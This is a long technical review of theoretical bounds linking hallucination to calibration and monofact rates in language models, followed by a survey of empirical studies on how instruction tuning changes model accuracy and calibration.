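In 2025 Kalai and colleagues derived the theorem from a more general result about telling valid text from errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, later presented the argument in *Nature*. They imagine a test in which half the items come from the training distribution, and are all valid, while the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. Let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of errors, with |V| and |E| their sizes. The test counts a string as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an "error" otherwise. Then

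generation error ≥ 2 × (classification error) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the single-threshold miscalibration from the rescaling argument.

The factor of 2 comes from treating the two kinds of mistake separately. An error that the model wrongly counts as valid makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Valid strings that the model wrongly counts as errors all lie below the threshold. The source gives these strings some total probability, and a model with a small δ must give nearly the same total to all strings below the threshold. Valid strings can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, since each gets no more than 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

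For arbitrary facts, the classification error is easy to calculate. Suppose the training data never mention a certain person's birthday, and the model accepts 30% of the 365 dates as valid. It rejects the true date with a probability of 70% and accepts a random wrong date with a probability of 30%. Half the test items are true dates and half are wrong ones, so the error is (70% + 30%) / 2 = 50%. The error is 50% whatever share of dates the model accepts. If people with unseen birthdays account for 20% of the test, the model misclassifies at least 10% of it. Doubling this gives a generation error of about 20%, which equals the missing mass.

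This route needs less calibration than the original theorem, because the model and the source have to agree at only one threshold. It also covers prompts and abstention. Theorem 2 of the 2025 paper supposes that each prompt has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others. The source sometimes gives that answer and otherwise gives "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with a real answer, divided by the number of training samples, N. If every prompt has the same number of wrong answers, W, then with 99% probability

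error ≥ sr − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

for any training method, and some calibrated model achieves

error ≤ sr − sr/(W + 1) + 13/√N.

For birthdays, W is 364. With a singleton rate of 0.2, the lower and upper bounds are 0.08 and 0.21 for a million samples, and 0.19 and 0.20 for a billion. Theorem 2 therefore gives a useful result for birthdays, where the original bound gave none, but it needs a very large dataset to be precise.

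The model behind the upper bound shows why putting "I don't know" into the training data doesn't eliminate false answers. It repeats the answers it saw in training. On an unseen prompt, it abstains exactly as often as the source would and otherwise picks an answer at random. If the source gives a date for 70% of such questions, the model guesses 70% of the time, although it has not been trained on any of those dates. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) proves that the model is calibrated at every threshold, not just at 1/|E|. A stricter definition of calibration would therefore not raise the minimum by much.

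The classification view also covers errors unrelated to rare facts, such as those that occur when a model cannot represent a pattern. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it cannot use an earlier "she" or "he" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "out of". If the two cases are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Miscalibration doesn't lower this minimum. The δ term disappears from the bound when each prompt has exactly one right answer and the model cannot abstain, because there is no safe response to which the model could move its probability.

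### Experiments with controlled facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation on small models, for which they could control how often each fact appeared. Their first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each fact was a real film record that listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Miao and Kearns repeated each record a random number of times, drew 10,000 samples to train each model and had it generate 10,000 records. They could vary the monofact rate from near 0 to near 100% by changing the distribution of the repeats.

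The hallucination rate rose almost linearly with the monofact rate, from about 0% to about 50% at a monofact rate of 100%. If the theorem's conditions hold here, that final rate is possible only with a miscalibration of roughly 0.5 or more. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration also rose with the monofact rate. They did not try to fit the bound as an equation, because the coefficients varied greatly with the model and the data.

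They then changed miscalibration while keeping the training data, and therefore the monofact rate, the same. After training a bigram model, they added one extra count for every pair of items in a small subset of the records, which made the model overconfident about those records. Doing this for 312 records, about 6% of the data, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. When they added the extra counts for all the records, the effect vanished, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

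The second set of experiments used four older transformer models, two sizes of Google's T5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-2, fine-tuned on 10,000 invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job and employer. For T5-Small, with a monofact rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. Miscalibration rose and stayed high. The model's accuracy at completing prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" stayed about the same, while without the repetition it kept improving slowly.

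The results for GPT-2 complicate this, because repeating examples late in training increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, while repeating them early reduced it by 8–10%. In the T5 models, early repetition made no difference to the final rate. Repeating examples both early and late had little or no effect in any of the four models. Miao and Kearns suggest that the difference comes from the architecture, and most of today's chat models are built like GPT-2. These results don't contradict the theorem, since miscalibration only makes a lower hallucination rate possible. But they mean that a developer can't count on reducing falsehoods by making a model less calibrated.

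Part of the gain may also come from the model simply generating a few emphasised biographies repeatedly. Those biographies are true, so repeating them reduces the rate of false statements. Miao and Kearns acknowledge this danger and compare it to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features. Their biographies also had little structure beyond the facts themselves, so the experiments don't show how heavy repetition would affect a model's ability to learn general rules.

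### Which falsehoods the theorem explains

The bound applies to each type of fact separately. If half of all posts about lunches appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of the lunch posts it generates. If nearly every fact of some type appears many times, the bound for that type is close to zero. Kalai and colleagues give country capitals as an example, and models rarely get those wrong.

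Calibration does not explain invented citations, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a paper nobody cites usually appears on its author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes, so the monofact rate for publications should be low. They suggest that limited capacity may be the cause. Although a model may have far more parameters than there are articles, those parameters must also store everything else. Limited capacity would also explain why looking up references in a database helps, even one built entirely from the training data.

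Some facts appear only once even in a copy of most of the web. Kalai and Vempala give the example of minutes of public meetings, which contain many unremarkable facts that nobody repeats. In many collections that follow a power law, a constant share of the items appears exactly once no matter how large the collection grows, so more data does not necessarily lower the monofact rate. Developers also remove duplicate documents before training, which turns some repeated facts into monofacts. Miao and Kearns question this practice based on their results, although developers use it largely to prevent overfitting.

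The theorem also does not apply to facts that follow rules. A model can learn to compare numbers and then correctly write that 572 is less than 120,523, even if nobody has ever written it before. When a model gets such a statement wrong, the error has another cause, such as failing to apply the rule. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, goes through the word letter by letter and counts correctly. Similarly, the theorem does not cover false statements about a document in the prompt, because the model could check its summary against the text.

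A rival explanation is that a model continues from its own guesses as if they were known facts. The sentence "she was born on 7 March" is evidence that the writer knew the date if a person wrote it, but not if a model picked the date at random. The model may then add a matching age or star sign. Muru Zhang and colleagues make a related proposal, in which a model writes a plausible opening that no true ending fits. Kalai and Vempala reply that the probability of a document is the product of its token probabilities, so training on the next token and training on whole documents are statistically the same task. Generating one token at a time can cause errors because computation is limited, but it adds no statistical reason to hallucinate.

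The two explanations are compatible, since the theorem explains the first made-up date and the rival account explains the details that follow from it. The theorem doesn't cover those details because it assumes that each document contains only one factoid.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala write that their result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". It applies only to calibrated models, and developers can change a model after pretraining. As a simple counterexample, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. According to OpenAI's summary of their 2025 paper, accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but a model can avoid hallucinating on those by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues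 think hallucinations persist after post-training largely because tests give no credit for abstaining.

A model does not become truthful just by giving up calibration, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked what a model in Kalai and Vempala's setting would have to give up to avoid hallucinating. The answer is innovation, their word for giving any probability to statements outside the training data. A model that never innovates cannot hallucinate, because all its statements come from true data. A model that does innovate almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. If K is the largest possible number of facts and |U| is the number of unseen statements, then with probability 1 − ε

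hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(ε|U|)).

Suppose there are a million unseen statements for each fact, and a model gives 10% of its probability to unseen statements. With 99% confidence, at least 9.999% of what it generates is false. Neither calibration nor the size of the training set appears in this bound.

Das and Srivastava tested the idea on models that predict each word from the preceding one to six words. On invented personal records like those of Miao and Kearns, every generated record that was not in the training data was false, so the innovation rate equaled the rate of false records. On about 2,350 customer reviews, they asked human and AI judges whether each generated text could be a review, and the share the judges rejected closely followed the innovation rate. Plausibility as a review is a weak measure of truth, and these models are far simpler than today's.

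The result also depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is plainly false for arithmetic or grammar, where a model can innovate without error. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucination without stopping innovation. They treat a model that can look things up as one with a larger set of known statements, so lookup helps only while the model stays within that set.

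Another line of theory reaches a similar trade-off without using probabilities. As Das and Srivastava describe it, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that a program given only valid strings from an unknown language can eventually generate new strings that are all valid. This is surprising because a classic result from 1967 shows that such a program cannot in general identify the language. However, the program gives up breadth, which is the ability to produce the full range of valid strings. Kalai and colleagues summarise this work, together with a 2025 paper by Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues, as showing that for many classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or lack breadth. Breadth has much the same role here as calibration has in the theorem. The copying model in the four-factoid example makes no errors,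 but it never states C, which is true. Unlike the theorem, the work on languages concerns what happens eventually, with unlimited examples, so it gives no error rate to compare with a monofact rate.

Others argue on different grounds that hallucinations are inevitable. Das and Srivastava list work by Changlong Wu and colleagues, who use learning theory without assuming calibration, and by Ziwei Xu and colleagues, who use computability theory. Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues reply in the title of a 2025 paper that hallucinations are inevitable "but can be made statistically negligible". A proof that the hallucination rate is above zero matters little to a user if the rate can be one in a billion. Kalai and Vempala's bound matters more in practice because it can be large, but it applies only to calibrated models.

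In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues conclude that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". This is true of generative calibration, but a model can lack generative calibration without being overconfident. Suppose the source always answers questions about birthdays, and 20% of the questions concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training data. A model gives the right date for the other 80%, with full confidence, and says "I don't know" to the rest, so it makes no errors. Because the source never says "I don't know", the model's δ is 0.20, just enough to cancel a singleton rate of 0.2. But its expected calibration error on the questions it answers with 100% confidence is zero, because all those answers are right.

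## What instruction tuning does to accuracy and calibration

The model in the last example loses generative calibration without becoming overconfident, but in most measurements, real post-training also makes models overconfident.

### The zero-shot gain

Instruction tuning became standard after two results, the first of which came in 2021. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google trained a base model with 137 billion parameters on more than 60 language datasets rewritten as instructions. To test whether the model could do kinds of task it had never practised, they grouped the datasets by type and left the whole type being tested out of training. The tuned model, FLAN, beat the zero-shot performance of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On several of them it also beat GPT-3 with examples in the prompt. The gain was smaller on tasks that already look like ordinary text, such as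 finishing an incomplete sentence, because an instruction adds little there.

In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time if GPT-3 received only the request, and 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt also included examples. A tie would be 50%, so the examples closed a good part of the gap without further training.

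Post-training may therefore add little ability and mostly make existing ability easier to reach. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) tests this directly by comparing GPT-4's scores before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice questions from 28 exams and exam sections. The prompts contained solved problems with explanations. The base model averaged 73.7%, and the RLHF model 74.0%.

Scores on individual exams moved much more than the average. They fell on 15 of the 28 exams and rose on 13. AP Chemistry (a US advanced high-school exam) rose by 13 points, and AP Microeconomics fell by 13. Some of this is probably noise, since the chemistry exam has only 60 questions and the gain is eight of them. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams comes mainly from pretraining. It did not compare the two versions on essay questions, because its way of collecting essays probably favoured a model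 that follows instructions.

TruthfulQA gave a different result. The base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on these questions about common misconceptions, and RLHF then raised its score substantially. (OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data included any of the questions.) Even this gain could come from better access to what the model had already learned. Common text often repeats the misconceptions, so a base model may give the popular answer even when it has also learned the correct one. The exam scores are better evidence because the solved problems removed most of the base model's disadvantage in format, and the difference in accuracy then almost disappeared.

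### GPT-4's calibration before and after

The same report contains the best-known evidence that post-training can harm calibration. OpenAI plotted reliability diagrams for GPT-4 on a subset of MMLU before and after post-training. It counted all four options of each question and used the probability of each option's letter as the confidence. The base model's results lie almost on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE is 0.074.

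GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 is large for a measure that counts all four answer options, because counting them all makes the number smaller. Suppose a model puts all its confidence in one option every time and is right 85% of the time. Its chosen options make up a quarter of the data, and their confidence is 15 points too high. The other three options get no confidence, but one of them is correct the remaining 15% of the time. The ECE is then (0.15 + 0.15) / 4 = 0.075, even though the model is completely certain of every wrong answer it gives. GPT-4's similar ECE doesn't mean that it was certain of everything.

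OpenAI did not say which part of post-training worsened calibration. The report also gives no Brier scores or accuracy for the subset, so readers can't tell from the plots whether better answers made up for worse probabilities. Accuracy on the exams hardly changed, which suggests that they did not.

### Six pairs of open models

Open models allow more careful comparisons because anyone can run the base and tuned versions on the same questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this on MMLU with a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The tuned versions were the developers' released chat models. Such models often start a reply with a word like "Certainly" or "Sure", which could distort the probabilities of the answer letters, so the team ran each one with and without its chat template. The table gives accuracy, ECE and Brier score for three of the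 six pairs.

| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74%, 0.06, 0.12 | 79%, 0.08, 0.14 | 79%, 0.11, 0.14 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81%, 0.04, 0.11 | 82%, 0.11, 0.13 | 83%, 0.14, 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49%, 0.06, 0.20 | 57%, 0.38, 0.38 | 58%, 0.42, 0.42 |

Across all six pairs, tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. Post-training itself therefore caused most of the increase in calibration error, but the proportions varied by model. The template accounted for almost half of the increase in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and almost none in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen.

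The Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, got worse too, by an average of 0.065 from tuning and 0.015 from the template. The smaller Llama's accuracy rose from 63% to 69%, which lowered the uncertainty term of its Brier score from 0.23 to 0.21. The score would have fallen if the other two terms had stayed the same. Instead it rose from 0.17 to 0.20, so the better answers did not make up for the worse probabilities.

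The paper describes an ECE and a Brier score that count all four options, but Gemma's Brier score of 0.42 is too high for that, because a model that is right 58% of the time can't score worse than about 0.35. A model would score about 0.42 if it were scored only on its chosen answers and were almost certain of every one, since it would be wrong by nearly 1 on 42% of them. If the scores do count only the chosen answers, four of the six chat models, but none of the base models, would get a better Brier score by giving every answer a confidence equal to their average accuracy.

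The test also appears to be small. Fifteen of the eighteen reported accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests 285 questions, or five for each subject in MMLU. The template's average accuracy gain would then be about three questions, which could easily be chance. With so few answers, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of a few points, so the base models may be better calibrated than their scores suggest. But the average ECE increase of 13 points from tuning is much too large to explain this way.

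Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models directly for their confidence in each option. They recorded P(True), a stated percentage, and one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", and converted the phrases to evenly spaced numbers. The next table shows the average ECE over the six models.

| Confidence measure | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
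| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base version on all three measures, with or without the template. The template itself had a less consistent effect, and for P(True) it reduced the error in three of the six models. The errors for stated confidence are so large because three of every four options are wrong, so a model that always stated 100% would have an ECE of 0.75. The chat version of Gemma 3 4B came close, at 0.71. The prompt contributed to these errors by presenting each option as the model's own answer, which the team examined in a separate experiment.

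### When tuning seems to help

Some measurements show no damage, or even an improvement. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared the base and tuned versions of seven open models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, zero-shot on five question sets. Besides ECE, they used static calibration error (SCE), which also accounts for the probabilities of the options the model did not choose. They took the confidence from the full text of each option, from the least probable token in that text, or from the option's letter.

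When Oh and Hwang used the full text and measured calibration with ECE, tuning sometimes improved it, as with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. In those cases, SCE rose or hardly changed. When they used the least probable token, SCE fell by 1% to 6% for two models on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. When they used letters, SCE rose for every model on every question set.

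Oh and Hwang treat this last combination as the strictest test. Options such as "2.2x10^11 kg" and "2.2x10^14 kg" share most of their tokens, so their full texts get similar probabilities regardless of which is correct. Using letters avoids this problem but changes the task. A base model can judge HellaSwag's continuations directly as text, but a lettered list turns them into a multiple-choice question. The harm may therefore be most consistent for lettered questions, which most studies use.

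The loss of calibration depended more on the model than on the questions. OLMo had the largest increase in SCE on all the question sets and Qwen the smallest. Size doesn't fully explain the ranking, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 did worse than the 7-billion-parameter Mistral on some sets. Oh and Hwang attribute the differences mainly to the data and methods each developer used after pretraining, since the models have similar designs. If they are right, following instructions doesn't require a fixed loss of calibration.

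The conflict is sharper when models state their confidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) tested the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on school science questions (ARC-Easy), MMLU and Commonsense QA. It measured confidence first from the relative probabilities of the possible answers, then by asking the model for the probability that its chosen answer was correct. Tuning raised the ECE of the answer probabilities in all nine combinations of model and question set. On MMLU it went from 4 points to 21 for Qwen, from 1 to 22 for Mistral and from 0.5 to 6 for Llama. But tuning lowered the ECE of the stated confidence in six of the nine. The table of Llama's results shows how both can happen. Each cell gives the base model first and the tuned model second.

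| Question set | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 82%, 82% | 49%, 90% | 0.330, 0.085 |
| Commonsense QA | 71%, 76% | 47%, 91% | 0.240, 0.159 |
| MMLU | 64%, 68% | 48%, 92% | 0.166, 0.237 |

The base model's stated confidence was close to 50% on all three sets and the tuned model's was close to 90%, although the questions differed considerably in difficulty. Calibration improved on the easy science questions, where 90% is nearer to the true accuracy than 49%, and got worse on MMLU, where 90% is further away. The averages show little sign that either version adjusted its stated confidence to the difficulty of the questions. ECE can therefore fall after tuning simply because the model's usual stated confidence is close to its accuracy on an easy test.

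This also explains most of the disagreement with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that tuning made stated confidence worse in every model. They asked about all four options, so a model that usually states 90% gave far too high a confidence for the three wrong ones, whereas Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the chosen answer, which was usually right. Both groups found that tuning increased the error for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the only combination they both tested.

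Accuracy barely moved in several of the nine combinations, but on Commonsense QA Mistral gained 12 points and Qwen lost 3. Confidence rose in all nine by both measures, even where accuracy fell.

Proskurina and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether more confident models also vary their wording less. They had each model write five explanations for its chosen answer and measured their overlap. After tuning, the explanations were more alike in all nine combinations. On Commonsense QA, this remained true when they compared only questions on which both versions chose the same answer and cut the explanations to equal lengths. However, the range of words within the explanations grew in some combinations and shrank in others, and neither measure of variety reliably followed the changes in calibration. The greater similarity still matters for methods that estimate confidence from agreement among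 repeated answers, because agreement among five nearly identical explanations from a tuned model is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent attempts.

### Confidence in languages the training left out

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* that overconfidence from tuning spreads beyond the kinds of text in the tuning data. This suggests that tuning raises confidence even where it teaches the model nothing. They tuned Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B themselves, using only supervised instruction tuning, so RLHF and other later stages can't have affected the results. The tuning datasets were from widely used languages, and they tested the models on translated versions of MMLU in 42 languages and of a harder successor in 29.

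On the 42-language test, accuracy rose by 1 to 5 points and ECE rose in all six combinations of model and tuning data. Llama's ECE went from 0.02 to 0.07 with either dataset. Gemma's went from 0.05 to 0.19 with the Tulu 3 dataset and to 0.32 with OpenHermes, although its accuracy was about the same after both. In Yoruba, a West African language absent from the tuning data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same.

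Accuracy improved considerably on the harder test, for instance from 14% to 25% for Gemma with OpenHermes, which doesn't fit the paper's summary that gains were marginal or absent. Mistral's ECE fell slightly on this test with both datasets, from 0.15 to 0.13, but across the two tests ECE rose in ten of the twelve combinations. On the 42-language test, Mistral's ECE rose by only 1 to 3 points, which agrees with the Apple team's finding that instruction tuning alone left a Mistral model fairly well calibrated. Supervised tuning can thus cause serious overconfidence, but how much depends on the model and the data.

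### Outcomes that are uncertain in themselves

Every question so far has had a right answer, so a model that knew everything could be 100% confident and perfectly calibrated. These tests therefore can't distinguish a model that expresses uncertainty well from one that knows a lot. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) uses questions that nobody could answer with certainty. The model was given ten facts about a person from a US census survey, such as age and sex, and had to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. People with the same ten facts can have very different incomes, so even the best possible forecast is often far from 0% or 100%.

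Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models zero-shot on data about 160,000 people. They presented the two possible answers as options A and B, in both orders, and averaged the probabilities. The base models were badly calibrated too, with an ECE between 0.14 and 0.25, but most of them were underconfident, whereas the tuned models were overconfident. The base models' probabilities clustered around 50%, while the tuned models' were often close to 0% or 100%. A conventional statistical model trained on 1.5 million census records had an ECE of about zero.

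Instruction tuning made the largest Llama 3's probabilities more extreme but no more informative. The base version was 7 points underconfident on average, and the tuned version was 22 points overconfident. Both had an AUROC of 0.86, so they ranked people by their chance of a high income equally well. Accuracy was 70% before tuning and 69% after, but the Brier score worsened from 0.20 to 0.27.

In a second experiment, Cruz and colleagues gave Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B model two facts about each person, then added two more at a time. Both the base and tuned versions were less confident when they had fewer facts, as they should be. But at every step the tuned version's probabilities were spread far more widely, with a standard deviation between 0.16 and 0.41, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the base version.

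Base models are fairly well calibrated on exam questions in a familiar format, but they were not calibrated here. Some of their underconfidence may come from the procedure, since averaging over both orders moves the result towards 50% if a model strongly prefers option A whichever answer it holds. The base models also had the kind of bias that contextual calibration corrects. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 ranked people well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but gave the right answer only 38% of the time because its probabilities were systematically too high or too low for 50% to work as the threshold.

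Prompting the models for a probability between 0 and 1 lowered the ECE on the income question for eight of the nine tuned models. GPT-4o mini's ECE dropped from 0.24 to 0.05, but the tuned Llama 3 70B's fell only from 0.27 to 0.25, and that of the ninth model, Yi 34B, rose. The ranking usually got slightly worse, with GPT-4o mini's AUROC falling from 0.85 to 0.83.

On the income question, instruction tuning didn't consistently improve the calibration of these stated numbers, although it does according to the paper's summary. Among the eight available pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned version had the lower ECE in four and the higher ECE in four. With lettered answers, tuning increased the error in six of the eight. Tuning therefore harms the probabilities of answer letters most consistently, as the comparison by Oh and Hwang also suggests, and a tuned model's stated probability can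 sometimes be much better calibrated than its letter probabilities.

### What is known about the leading models

Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 72 billion parameters or from old closed models. The developers of the leading models could easily provide more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine technical reports and model cards, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. They found no calibration results in any of them, though all nine contained scores on dozens of other tests. The 2023 GPT-4 report is their only example of a developer publishing the effect of post-training on calibration. They present the review as an illustration, acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases, and do not cover models released since.

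Developers could report calibration with little extra work, since most of the tests in those reports already supply the data for it, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. But outsiders can measure calibration from token probabilities only if the developer's interface returns them, and they can't run the base version of a closed model unless the developer releases it.

The available outside measurements suggest that one model's calibration is a poor guide to another's. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar confidence. On MMLU, *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini had a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7%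 of the questions and GPT-4o on 22.7%. That confidence is too high only if some of those answers were wrong.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues included GPT-5.2, the most recent closed model in these studies, in a short test on MMLU. They reported how much its ECE and confidence changed when the prompt presented an answer as the model's own instead of the user's. They did not report the ECE itself, so the test doesn't show how well calibrated GPT-5.2 is overall.

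## How supervised instruction tuning makes models overconfident

Supervised instruction tuning uses the same proper loss as pretraining, so it isn't obvious why calibration suffers. One possible reason is that the rescaling argument applies only to text like the training data. A tuning set is small, and the exam questions researchers use to test calibration may look quite different from it. Developers also go through the tuning set several times, so the loss on those examples can keep falling after the loss on new text has stopped falling.

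In their paper on *BaseCal*, a method that uses the base model's confidence, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the fully open model Olmo 2 on free-form trivia questions. After each kind of post-training they tested, the model was less well calibrated than the base model. Researchers have proposed several reasons why the supervised stage harms calibration, and these could all be true.

### Narrow data and repeated passes

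Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on Alpaca, which an OpenAI model generated from 175 tasks written by people, and on OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. They took the same number of examples from each dataset, trained for three passes, and then tested the models on ordinary text, names in Wikipedia passages and MMLU.

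Fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration the most. After one pass on OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, but its ECE rose quickly in later passes. Accuracy stayed roughly stable, so the later passes seem mainly to have changed the model's confidence. Zhu and colleagues also tested checkpoints of another model, Pythia, and found that calibration generally improved during pretraining, so longer training isn't harmful in itself.

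They also compared full tuning, which changes all the model's weights, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the weights and trains a small number of added ones. The LoRA models were better calibrated on all three tests. Extra passes often changed their ECE by only about 0.001, while the fully tuned models became visibly worse. (The paper plots the other ECE changes without stating their size.)

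One explanation is that LoRA preserves what the model learned in pretraining. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) makes this argument for RoBERTa, an older model that was well calibrated at filling in missing words. Another possible explanation is that a LoRA model learns less from the tuning data, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two.

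The experiments deliberately varied the dataset, the number of passes and the use of LoRA, so the evidence that these affect calibration is good. The evidence for why Alpaca did more harm is weaker. Zhu and colleagues suggest that its examples are too alike, and a plot shows its responses clustering more tightly than OpenAssistant's, but they acknowledge that this explanation rests mostly on intuition. The two datasets also differ in authorship and style, and no experiment changed only how varied the examples were.

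Overconfidence after instruction tuning must depend on more than whether the data is machine-written. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, tuned three base models on Alpaca, Tulu 3 and OpenHermes. Alpaca and OpenHermes are both synthetic, yet Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.113 on MMLU after tuning on Alpaca and only 0.038 after OpenHermes. The choice of dataset hardly affected Gemma 2 2B, whose ECE was between 0.34 and 0.35 with all three.

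Their theoretical explanation uses an upper bound on calibration error for unfamiliar data. The bound gets looser as the model's internal features become more dependent on one another, and they cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning makes features less diverse. But they did not report measuring the features of their own tuned models, and a looser bound does not imply that the error is actually larger.

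Zhu and colleagues also continued training the Alpaca model with RLHF for three passes and found no significant further loss of calibration. This doesn't show that RLHF is harmless, because the model was already badly calibrated when RLHF began. The team also used LoRA for the RLHF training, and LoRA had limited the loss of calibration from supervised tuning.

### Examples the model already knows

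Tuning data inevitably include things the model learned in pretraining. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, tested whether this overlap causes overconfidence. They asked Llama 3 8B each training question several times and used its answers to sort the questions into known and unknown. They then built six equal-sized training sets from OpenBookQA, ranging from entirely unknown to entirely known questions.

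The more known questions the tuning set contained, the worse the tuned model's calibration was, both on new OpenBookQA questions and on two other question sets. Replacing only a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones raised the ECE. The pattern also appeared in three other models, and with full tuning as well as LoRA.

The training curves suggest how this happens. For the model trained on known questions, accuracy on the test set stopped rising after about 200 steps, but confidence kept climbing. For the model trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. After 600 steps, that model also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.77 for the model trained on known questions.

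Training with cross-entropy loss can raise a model's confidence without making its answers more accurate. Suppose a model already gives the right answer to a training question a probability of 80%. Its answer can't become more correct, but raising the probability to 99% cuts the loss from 0.22 to 0.01. If the model gets every training question right, 100% confidence is perfectly calibrated on the training set. That confidence is excessive only on new questions, some of which the model gets wrong.

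Although the experiment is an intervention, it doesn't fully separate prior knowledge from difficulty, because known questions also tend to be easier. All the models were already instruction-tuned, so the results apply most directly to further tuning for a particular task, and only by extension to the step from a base model to a chat model.

Removing known questions does not reliably fix overconfidence. When Wang and colleagues deleted a quarter of them from the original training sets, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, but got worse on OpenBookQA. Removing them may also make the model less truthful, since Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that teaching a model new facts during fine-tuning can increase hallucination.

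*The Magic Correlations* (2026) offers weaker evidence that pretraining data affect calibration after tuning. Across tasks, the correlation between models' confidence and their accuracy was about 0.8 for science and negative for commonsense. The paper concludes that instruction tuning can't easily override the effects of the pretraining data. Such correlations don't establish a cause, and they don't measure calibration directly, because a model that was 20 points overconfident on every task could still have a correlation of 1.

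### Learning the format and the answer together

A base model that receives a bare multiple-choice question may be unsure which option is right, and also unsure whether to begin its reply with a letter. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty:

P(answer | question) = P(answer | question, format) × P(format | question)

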